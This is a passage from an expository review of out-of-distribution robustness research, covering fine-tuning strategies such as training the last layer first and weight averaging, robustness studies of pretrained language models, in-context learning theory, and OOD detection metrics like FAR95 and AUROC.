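Suppose a two-layer model outputs $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$. The first layer computes the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the last layer multiplies it by $v$. The correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1, so setting $v = 2$ would make the model right on every input. The new task needs a new last layer, so $v$ starts at 0. As before, $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data.

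If training changes only the last layer, $v$ moves to 2 and the model is right everywhere. If training changes all the weights, both $v$ and $b_1$ grow until $vb_1 = 2$. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ at its starting value of −1, so training ends at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. The weight $b_2$ is still 1. The model's output is now

$$2x_1 + 1.25x_2,$$

which is perfect on the training data and too low whenever $x_2$ is positive. Training changed the feature for familiar inputs and adjusted the last layer to match, but the last layer no longer fits the unchanged part of the feature.

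The remedy is to train the last layer alone first, then all the layers together. In the example, $v$ reaches 2 in the first stage, which leaves no error to correct in the second, so $b_1$ stays at 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the last layer starts at random, full fine-tuning has some OOD error throughout training, so stopping early can't remove it. Training the last layer first, with the same perfect features, leaves no OOD error.

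Real networks are nonlinear and their features are imperfect, so the researchers also compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts. They used ResNet-50s with several kinds of pretraining, and CLIP for the ImageNet tests.

| Accuracy | All layers at once | Last layer only | Last layer first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, ID | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Average, OOD | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
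| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a close replica | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Training only the last layer gave higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were the CIFAR-10 replica and ImageNet-V2, which both closely resemble the training data. Most of the average difference comes from three tests: ImageNet-R (70.6% with last-layer training, 52.4% with full fine-tuning), ImageNet-A (45.7% and 27.8%) and the sketch test in the table. On the sketch test, full fine-tuning was also less accurate on ID data, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images.

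The researchers also measured how far features moved during fine-tuning. On one of the animal datasets, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for ID pictures and 0.0167 for OOD pictures. The OOD features moved less, as the theory predicts, but only by about 11%, whereas in the two-layer example the feature for unseen inputs doesn't move at all. Training the last layer first reduced the movement to about 0.001 for both groups, which supports the explanation much more strongly.

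Training only the last layer isn't always more robust than full fine-tuning. When Kumar and colleagues repeated one comparison with a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy (71%) than training only the last layer (66%). *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on six kinds of training picture, including photographs and quick drawings. Training only the last layer had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. The results may differ because some pretrained features suit the new task better than others, and a new last layer can't supply information that the features lack.

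### Averaging the weights

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, starting with the last layer that CLIP builds from written class names. Fine-tuning lowered average OOD accuracy by 4.8 points. The last layer already worked well before fine-tuning, so bad initialisation of that layer can't explain the drop.

Their remedy is to keep a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, and average it with the weights from afterwards, $\theta_1$:

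$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
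| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and all layers fine-tuned | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The averaged model was more accurate than either of the two models it was averaged from on every test, including ordinary ImageNet. Fine-tuning alone reduced accuracy most on ImageNet-A, by 12.3 points. ImageNet-A contains only photographs, so the losses from fine-tuning can't all come from CLIP getting worse at recognizing drawings.

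When the zero-shot network's weights are averaged with those of the network fine-tuned from it, accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them. This is surprising because the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually does no better than guessing.

The turtle model suggests one reason for the gain. Its pretrained weights were (1, 0) and its fine-tuned weights (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). For the sea turtle on the beach, the averaged model outputs $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which has the right sign. It also gets the sign right on every training photograph, including those where the feet are unclear and the pretrained model outputs zero. Each set of weights gives the right sign in some cases where the other doesn't. Wortsman and colleagues found something similar in CLIP when they fine-tuned only the last layer. The zero-shot and fine-tuned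 models made different mistakes, and the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images but less confident on ImageNet.

The method also improved OOD performance on six other shifts compared with ordinary fine-tuning, including by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on camera traps. ID performance fell by at most 0.3 points. Averaging helped on both of those tests even though zero-shot CLIP's accuracy was below 30%. The main restriction is that the original model must already be able to do the task in some form. A network with a new, random last layer has no useful starting version to average with.

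ID accuracy is a poor guide to choosing settings such as the learning rate when fine-tuning without averaging. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points, but OOD accuracies that differed by as much as 8 points. Averaging made the result much less sensitive to these settings.

### Later methods

Several later methods try to protect robustness during fine-tuning. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, train only 13% as many parameters as CLIP's encoders contain. They test their method on searching for images by text and marking objects in a picture, as well as classification. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, use CLIP's text encoder to guide the fine-tuning of a model that will only classify images. They report better results than earlier methods on shifts from ImageNet and from DomainNet,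 the source of Kumar's sketch test.

*StarFT* (2025) also uses text, but to discourage the model from learning spurious rules, such as the one about water and sea turtles. It reports more consistent robustness across benchmarks than earlier methods. It also notes that researchers still don't know which parts of a zero-shot model's knowledge produce its effective robustness, which makes it hard to design a method that preserves exactly those parts.

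## Do the same changes make language models robust?

Pretraining makes language models more robust to several kinds of shift. Larger models usually get more shifted examples right, but among fine-tuned models, size has little to do with effective robustness. The evidence that self-attention alone helps is weak, because a transformer trained from random weights did no better under shift than an older kind of network.

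### The 2020 experiments

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared 13 language models on seven datasets. They created distribution shifts by splitting a dataset according to where its text came from, or by pairing two datasets for the same task:

| Task | Shift |
|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Short reviews by experts (SST-2) and long ones by amateurs (IMDb), in both directions |
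| Restaurant reviews, positive or negative | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Product reviews, one to five stars | Five kinds of clothing, plus music and films |
| How similar two sentences are in meaning | Image captions and video captions; headlines and other news sentences |
| Questions about news articles | CNN and the *Daily Mail* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | Telephone transcripts to letters and face-to-face conversation |

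The simplest model only counted words. Six others started from word2vec or GloVe, which give each word a fixed list of numbers learned from a large body of text. They combined these lists by averaging them or by using either a convolutional network or an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The rest were mostly pretrained transformers: BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

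The largest differences appeared on sentence similarity, where the score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. An LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on image captions and 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3. (The paper describes the LSTM's loss as "over 35%", but the loss is 37.4 points, or about half of its ID score.)

Some of the other shifts were mild. On MNLI, BERT Base trained on telephone transcripts got 81.4% on more transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation. The full MNLI results cover only pretrained transformers, so they don't show an advantage over older models. On restaurant reviews, the older models barely lost accuracy either. A convolutional network trained on reviews of American restaurants got 89.6% on American restaurants and between 88.6% and 89.4% on the other three cuisines.

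Higher accuracy on the training distribution doesn't explain all of the transformers' advantage. After training on IMDb, an LSTM with GloVe and BERT Base had similar accuracy on IMDb (91.3% and 91.8%), but on SST-2 the LSTM got 79.9% and BERT got 87.6%.

### Shifted tests can also be harder tests

An ID/OOD gap compares scores on two different tests, and one may be harder. On the news questions, an older question-answering model trained on CNN lost 9.3 points when tested on the *Daily Mail*, while the same model trained on the *Daily Mail* gained 6.2 points when tested on CNN. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the *Daily Mail* questions are probably harder.

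Their full results allow a fairer comparison, which holds the test fixed and changes the training data:

| Test | Training data | LSTM (word2vec) | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions | Video captions | 85.9 | 92.4 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Video captions | Image captions | 38.3 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
| News sentences | News sentences | 46.7 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
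| News sentences | Headlines | −1.9 | 69.9 | 63.6 | 75.5 |

The transformers keep their advantage in this comparison. The LSTM loses about 48 points on each test, while RoBERTa loses 0.6 on one and 11.3 on the other. The training sets may differ in quality as well as source, so the comparison isn't perfect.

DistilBERT, a smaller network distilled from BERT, is worse at the task than BERT Base, but the *Daily Mail* test gives little reason to call it less robust. The paper warns that distillation can reduce robustness, and DistilBERT did lose 10.2 points between CNN and the *Daily Mail*, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. But on the *Daily Mail* test, DistilBERT scored 34.8 after training on CNN and 36.7 after training on the *Daily Mail*, while BERT Base scored 46.7 and 48.2. Training on CNN instead of the *Daily Mail* therefore lowered the two models' scores by nearly the same amount, 1.9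 and 1.5 points.

### Larger models and more pretraining text

Larger BERT and ALBERT models did not have smaller ID/OOD gaps, unlike the larger image models in Hendrycks's other work. BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, but its gap between headlines and news sentences was 24.7 points, compared with 17.1 for BERT Base. On the other shifts, the two models' gaps were mostly within a point of each other.

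Even so, BERT Large usually had the higher OOD score. Excluding restaurant and product reviews, it beat BERT Base on eight of ten shifts, with a 13-point lead on the *Daily Mail* questions. Both exceptions involve the news sentences. The paper's heading for this result, "Bigger models are not always better", is true of the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores, but someone who only needs correct answers on new text would still usually pick BERT Large.

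RoBERTa beat BERT Large on all ten of these shifts. The two models have the same basic architecture, but RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text. This comparison is the paper's main evidence that more varied data improves robustness. RoBERTa's training procedure also differed, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

The amount of pretraining text can't fully explain the difference in robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GloVe learned from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT from about 3 billion, yet the models that used GloVe were far less robust. They suggest that the type of pretraining task may matter. Another likely reason is how much of the network starts from pretrained weights. GloVe supplies only a list of numbers for each word, the same in every sentence, so the network that combines the words still starts from random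 weights. BERT's pretraining also trains the layers that combine words.

### Attention without pretraining

Every transformer in the 2020 paper was pretrained, while the older networks had at most pretrained word vectors, so comparing them can't separate the effect of self-attention from that of pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) included the missing control, a BERT Base model trained from random weights.

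They tested models on two spurious correlations. In the training set MNLI, if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second sentence usually follows from the first. This shortcut fails in the test set HANS. For example, "The judge left" doesn't follow from "The lawyer who called the judge left". The other training set, QQP, consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, and pairs that use the same words usually mean the same thing. In the test set PAWS, such pairs often differ in meaning because its makers swapped words around.

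| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, an older network built from LSTMs | 78.1% | 49.1% | 85.3% | 38.9% |
| BERT Base from random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

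Without pretraining, BERT did no better on HANS than guessing, and no better than ESIM, which doesn't use a transformer. The 12.6-point gain from pretraining can't come from the architecture, which was the same in both versions of BERT Base. The comparison didn't include an LSTM pretrained on the same text, so self-attention may still make pretraining more effective.

A larger model and more pretraining text both helped on HANS. BERT Large scored 8.9 points higher than BERT Base, and RoBERTa Base, which is no larger than BERT Base but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 11.6 points higher. This is stronger evidence that size helps than Hendrycks's, but it concerns only one shortcut. On PAWS, neither change made much difference, and pretrained BERT Base did worse than the version trained from scratch.

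### Learning from rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models did better on HANS because they had learned from the few training examples in which the shortcut fails. MNLI has 393,000 training examples, including 727 in which all the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The gains on HANS therefore may not mean that pretrained models understand language well enough to ignore the shortcut.

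The researchers tested this by removing examples that broke the shortcut, starting with those with the most overlapping words. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and with 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of examples at random made no difference. RoBERTa Large held up slightly better than the others.

Pretraining therefore let the models learn a pattern from far fewer examples, but they still couldn't handle one that was missing from the task data. This fits the earlier account of image models, in which pretraining leaves a network with less to memorise.

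The same mechanism can explain the failure on PAWS. QQP contains only 247 similar counterexamples, and they are harder to learn from. When trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS.

Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT Base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%, but most of this gain still needed the counterexamples in QQP. Removing 228 of them lowered accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%.

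Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when ID accuracy levels off would lose much of the robustness. In image models, by contrast, effective robustness often fell late in fine-tuning. This may be because fine-tuning on MNLI gives BERT the counterexamples it needs, whereas fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's photographs can damage what it learned about drawings in pretraining.

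### Question answering

Measuring effective robustness requires fitting a trend across many models, which none of these experiments does. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fitted one in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 transformer models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. The ID dataset was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles. The shifts were 15 other datasets, whose sources include product reviews, medical articles and English exams from Chinese schools.

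The score is F1, which here measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "three newspapers" and the model answers "three student newspapers", two of its three words are right and it has found both of the correct words. F1 combines the two fractions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times 1}{\frac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8.$$

Fully fine-tuned transformers followed the same trend whether they were designed to read the whole text at once, generate text one token at a time from what came before, or do both. No design was more robust than the others. The models were pretrained on different text, which could hide a small effect of design. The results also do not show how transformers compare with other networks.

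Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, where the pretraining text stayed the same, the number of parameters didn't correlate strongly with effective robustness either. Larger models generally did better on SQuAD, and their scores on the other datasets were higher by about the amount the trend predicts. This agrees with Hendrycks's result on the gap.

How people used the models mattered more:

| Method | Effective robustness |
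|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all of SQuAD, with a new last layer that marks the answer in the text | None (this is the baseline) |
| Fine-tuning only a small share of the parameters | No clear difference from full fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples, with the new last layer | About none |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples, with the model writing out the answer | Higher |
| In-context learning: one or four solved examples in the prompt, no training | Higher |
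| Zero-shot: only the text and the question | Higher |

Fine-tuning GPT models on more examples, from 16 up to 1,024, steadily reduced their effective robustness while improving their SQuAD scores. Two of the more robust models in that group, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, each have over a billion parameters and were the largest models fine-tuned on a few examples. They also share a design, so either their size or their design could explain their robustness.

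The advantage of prompting is smaller than it looks. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but their average OOD scores were similar. A user who wants correct answers on new text would therefore gain little by switching from fine-tuning to prompting. Shi and colleagues' objection about CLIP also applies here, because the zero-shot models never trained on SQuAD.

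Results on some of the 15 datasets also differ from the average. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, most zero-shot and in-context models were less robust than fine-tuned ones. Only the largest, such as the 175-billion-parameter OPT, were more robust.

### Were the early text shifts too mild?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that many earlier tests hardly changed the distribution. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists within each dataset, and compared the averages. SST and IMDb, the two sets of film reviews that Hendrycks and others had paired, had a similarity of 84.6 out of 100, compared with 33.7 for SST and Amazon product reviews. A T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews did better on IMDb (92.7%) than on Amazon (90.9%).

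The complaint that these shifts are mild is fair for pretrained models. But one of Hendrycks's LSTMs scored 26 points lower on SST-2 than on IMDb, so how severe a shift is can depend on the model.

Yuan and colleagues built a harder collection, BOSS, with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each of five tasks. They preferred OOD datasets that differed from the ID one and caused the largest loss of accuracy. The same T5 model got 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which contains sentences written to fool existing models. As with ImageNet-A, selecting for large losses can favor datasets that are difficult for reasons other than shift, and Yuan and colleagues did not try to separate shift from other sources of difficulty.

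The researchers then varied model size, training time, the number of examples and the share of weights they trained. ID and OOD scores were related in three main ways:

- For judging sentiment and finding names in text, OOD scores rose steadily with ID scores, though more slowly, so better models had *larger* gaps in percentage points.
- For question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first and then much faster.
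- For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, OOD scores first fell and then rose.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that in the last case models first learn to rely on shortcuts such as overlapping words, and only later learn the task. If so, making a small model somewhat larger could hurt and making it larger still could help, so studies of different model sizes could reach opposite conclusions. Yuan and colleagues also found one shift, from ordinary online comments to automatically altered ones, on which better ID scores went with worse OOD scores throughout.

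Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) came to a similar conclusion about the old tests in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They collected common pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers and fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets. For 14 of the pairs, at least one model had over 90% ID accuracy and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD test. A small model was enough for most of these pairs, so they are of little use for measuring the effect of size.

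Other tests remained hard. ANLI consists of examples written to make language models fail. Among models with at least 85% ID accuracy, the best scores on its three parts ranged from 49.6% to 66.0%.

### Larger models on edited questions

Researchers can also test robustness by making small, controlled edits to a question. CheckList is a method for writing such tests. Some add a typing error, which shouldn't change the answer, and others change a name or insert a "not", which should. Gupta and colleagues ran 53 CheckList tests on their models for recognising duplicate questions. Every model had over 89% accuracy on the ordinary test, but one scored only 51% on CheckList overall, and on seven of the CheckList tests no model scored above 60%.

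Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10% from one model size to the next larger one. The 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 were clearly better than the smaller ones. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters were no better than T5.

The researchers also used contrast sets, groups of nearly identical questions with different answers. A model counts as consistent on a group only if it gets every question right. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, had much lower consistency than accuracy on the original questions, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help. Part of this gap is expected, because a model that gets each question right 90% of the time, independently, would get all the questions in a group of four right only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time.

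Better training data seemed more promising than larger models. T5 trained on WANLI, a more carefully made dataset, had only 78.3% in-distribution accuracy, but lost less accuracy on several hard tests than models trained on the older datasets.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested Llama models from 2024 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted spurious cues in the data for post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. These are the results on one instruction-following task with the cue at its stronger level of 90%:

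| Post-training method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |

The largest model came first with one method, second with another and last with the third. With DPO on a different instruction-following task and the cue at 10%, the smallest model got 34.0% and the largest got 0.3%. The smallest model is from a slightly later release than the other two, so size isn't the only difference. Still, the results don't support the idea that a larger model will reliably ignore a bad cue in its post-training data.

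### What is out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

For a small model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, tweets are clearly a shift from the task data. A large language model may have read millions of tweets, and perhaps the test set itself. Yuan and colleagues compared both kinds of model on BOSS:

| Test | Small fine-tuned model | T5 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples in the prompt |
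|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (ID) | 90.9 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 51.1 | 77.2 |
| Tweets | 49.9 | 50.9 | 65.3 |
| MNLI (ID) | 89.4 | 90.6 | 68.1 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 65.2 | 49.5 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 93.1 | 94.4 | 82.8 |
| NewsQA | 63.8 | 66.4 | 50.4 |
| SearchQA | 37.5 | 34.8 | 64.1 |

The paper concludes that fine-tuned models are better on ID data and prompted large models are better on most OOD data, but the exceptions are large, including losses of about 14 points on both WANLI and NewsQA. The labels "ID" and "OOD" also mean little for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its prompt contained examples from the ID dataset, but it was trained on a huge collection of public text that may include any of these datasets. Its lower score on tweets than on product reviews could mean that the tweets are harder to classify.

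Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that time is the only confirmed shift for large language models, and that tests should therefore use data published after the pretraining data ends. Later work hasn't always followed that advice. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two OOD datasets were out of distribution for the models it tested. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still presents BOSS as a test of how well such models handle data unlike their training data.

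Testing on newly published text solves only part of the problem. A film review written last week can't have been in the pretraining data, but thousands of very similar reviews probably were. The CLIP experiments involved the same distinction between removing near-copies of a test sketch and removing all sketches. New text rules out memorised answers to those exact questions, but testing robustness to an unfamiliar kind of task requires a task that is rare in the pretraining data.

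### Learning a rare task from examples in the prompt

A recent theory describes tasks by how common they are in pretraining, instead of dividing them into ID and OOD. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) treat pretraining data as a mixture of tasks. Each task $\theta$ has a probability density $\pi(\theta)$, which is high for common tasks and low for rare ones. The prompt contains $T$ examples of some task $\theta^*$, and the model has to infer the task from them.

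They study an ideal predictor, which combines the examples with $\pi$ in the statistically best way. Let $D$ measure how far the inferred task is from the true one. Its expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \le \frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right),$$

where $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, selects the exact distance measure. More examples shrink the bound, and a rarer task enlarges it. If pretraining gave the task a density of zero, the error may not disappear however many examples the prompt contains.

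The shape of $\pi$ therefore matters a great deal for rare tasks. Suppose tasks are single numbers centred on zero and the prompt describes the task $\theta^* = 10$. If $\pi$ falls off like $e^{-\theta^2}$, then $\log(1/\pi)$ is about 100, ignoring constants. If it falls off like $1/\theta^4$, then $\log(1/\pi)$ is about $4\log 10 = 9.2$. A model pretrained with the first $\pi$ would need roughly eleven times as many examples to make the first term of the bound equally small.

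Heavy-tailed distributions, which fall off slowly, also have a disadvantage. Pretraining includes only a finite number of tasks, and Azizian and Hasan prove that their guarantee for unseen tasks gets weaker as the tails get heavier, so pretraining has to include more tasks to compensate.

They checked both predictions by training transformers on numerical problems such as linear regression. With unlimited pretraining tasks, lighter tails gave lower error on test tasks near the centre, and heavier tails gave lower error far from it. With few pretraining tasks, the advantage of heavier tails disappeared. None of the experiments used text, so it is still a hypothesis that language models would benefit from a larger share of rare tasks. We also can't learn much about size from the theory, since it assumes a model powerful enough to match the ideal predictor. Even that predictor learns rare tasks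 more slowly than common ones, so a larger model trained on the same mixture would too.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, look for a remedy by changing the attention temperature, which is the number that divides the scores before the softmax, normally $\sqrt{d}$. A larger divisor makes the weights more even, so the layer relies less on the single best match. In the earlier example with the dog's ear, raising the divisor from 2 to 4 would lower the weight on the tail from 0.67 to 0.51.

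Demir and Doğan derive the divisor that minimises a simplified transformer's error on linear regression under a given shift. They also report that adjusting the divisor helped two older models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, answer questions when some of the examples in the prompt were noisy. The method requires no retraining, but the best divisor depends on the means and variances of the shifted data, so a user has to know something about the shift before correcting for it.

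## Do the same changes help a model notice unfamiliar inputs?

Pretraining usually makes a model better at recognising inputs unlike its training data, and larger models usually do this better than smaller ones. Self-attention again seems unnecessary. Detection and OOD accuracy tend to improve together, but some models are good at one and poor at the other.

### Why detection counts as robustness

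A classifier for film reviews can only answer "positive" or "negative". Both answers are wrong for a post about motorcycle repairs, however accurate the classifier is. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore divide OOD robustness into the ability to generalise to new inputs that belong to one of the model's classes and the ability to detect inputs that don't. Detection lets the model abstain or switch to a more cautious procedure.

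The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $y$ for input $x$, the anomaly score is

$$a(x) = -\max_y p(y \mid x).$$

A review that the classifier labels positive with probability 0.97 scores −0.97. A motorcycle post that it labels positive with probability 0.60 scores −0.60, and this higher score marks the post as more likely to be unfamiliar. The method needs no further training and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it fails if the classifier is confident on such inputs.

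### How to score a detector

The false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95) is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is just loose enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose a test contains 20 unfamiliar motorcycle posts and 100 familiar film reviews. One post gets a confidence of 0.99, and the highest confidence among the other 19 is 0.90. To catch 19 of the 20, the detector must flag everything with a confidence of 0.90 or less. If 30 of the reviews also fall in that range, FAR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and a detector that flags at random scores 95%, because it has to flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of the posts.

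The medical-scan study also used AUROC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring would give 50%.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is roughly a detector's average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. If a detector guesses, its precision equals the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test, so the AUPR expected by chance depends on that share.

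### Film-review classifiers on other kinds of text

In their 2020 text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on the film reviews in SST-2 and then gave them text from five unrelated datasets. These were 20 Newsgroups (posts on topics such as computer hardware, motorcycles and space), the English halves of two translation datasets (Multi30K and WMT16), and sentence pairs from two datasets on whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and SNLI). The table gives FAR95 for each dataset and the average AUROC:

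| Model | 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 | Average FAR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100% | 61% | 100% | 81% | 100% | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| LSTM (word2vec) | 94% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 90% | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| Convolutional network (GloVe) | 71% | 63% | 56% | 63% | 63% | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| DistilBERT | 39% | 37% | 43% | 38% | 56% | 42.5% | 83.1% |
| BERT Base | 35% | 22% | 32% | 28% | 48% | 33.0% | 88.1% |
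| BERT Large | 29% | 23% | 29% | 28% | 44% | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 22% | 61% | 36% | 29% | 65% | 43.0% | 88.7% |

On 20 Newsgroups, the word-count model did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 17%. In about five out of six comparisons, it was more confident about a newsgroup post than about a film review. The paper reports false alarm rates of about 100% for older models on this dataset. That is true of the word-count and word-averaging models and nearly true of the LSTMs, but the convolutional networks had much lower rates, at 61% and 71%.

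The pretrained transformers beat chance on every dataset but were still far from reliable. Even BERT Large would flag about three in ten genuine reviews as unfamiliar. As with the accuracy results, the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining and self-attention.

Model size made little difference. BERT Large had a slightly lower average FAR95 than BERT Base and almost the same AUROC. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, had the best AUROC but a worse FAR95 than either. FAR95 uses a threshold loose enough to catch nearly all unfamiliar texts, so it depends heavily on the ones a model is most confident about. RoBERTa was apparently very confident about a small share of the captions in Multi30K, where its AUROC was 89% but its FAR95 was 61%. Whether more pretraining text helped therefore depends on whether the user needs to catch almost every unfamiliar text.

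### Noise and similar objects

The 2019 study of pretraining by Hendrycks and colleagues is a cleaner test because it compared networks of the same design with and without pretraining. They trained CNNs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at low resolution, and tested each on eight sets of unfamiliar pictures. For Tiny ImageNet, they removed its classes from the pretraining data.

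Average AUROC rose from 91.5% to 94.5% for CIFAR-10, from 69.4% to 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and from 71.8% to 73.9% for Tiny ImageNet. The averages hide large differences between the test sets:

| Unfamiliar pictures | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.8% | 96.5% | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Rademacher noise | 52.3% | 98.8% | 70.7% | 75.0% |
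| Textures | 73.5% | 79.7% | 68.7% | 72.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 74.5% | 79.6% | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 74.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-21K) | 75.5% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from the two kinds of random noise. The average over the other six sets rose only from 75.7% to 78.3%. The pretrained networks were no better at detecting objects from other classes, and on Tiny ImageNet they were slightly worse. The result for CIFAR-10 is more convincing, since pretraining helped on all eight sets, including pictures from CIFAR-100 (87.1% to 90.7%).

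Noise is also an unrealistic test for most uses. A camera-trap classifier will rarely receive pure static, but it may well receive a photo of a species that wasn't in its training data.

### ImageNet-O

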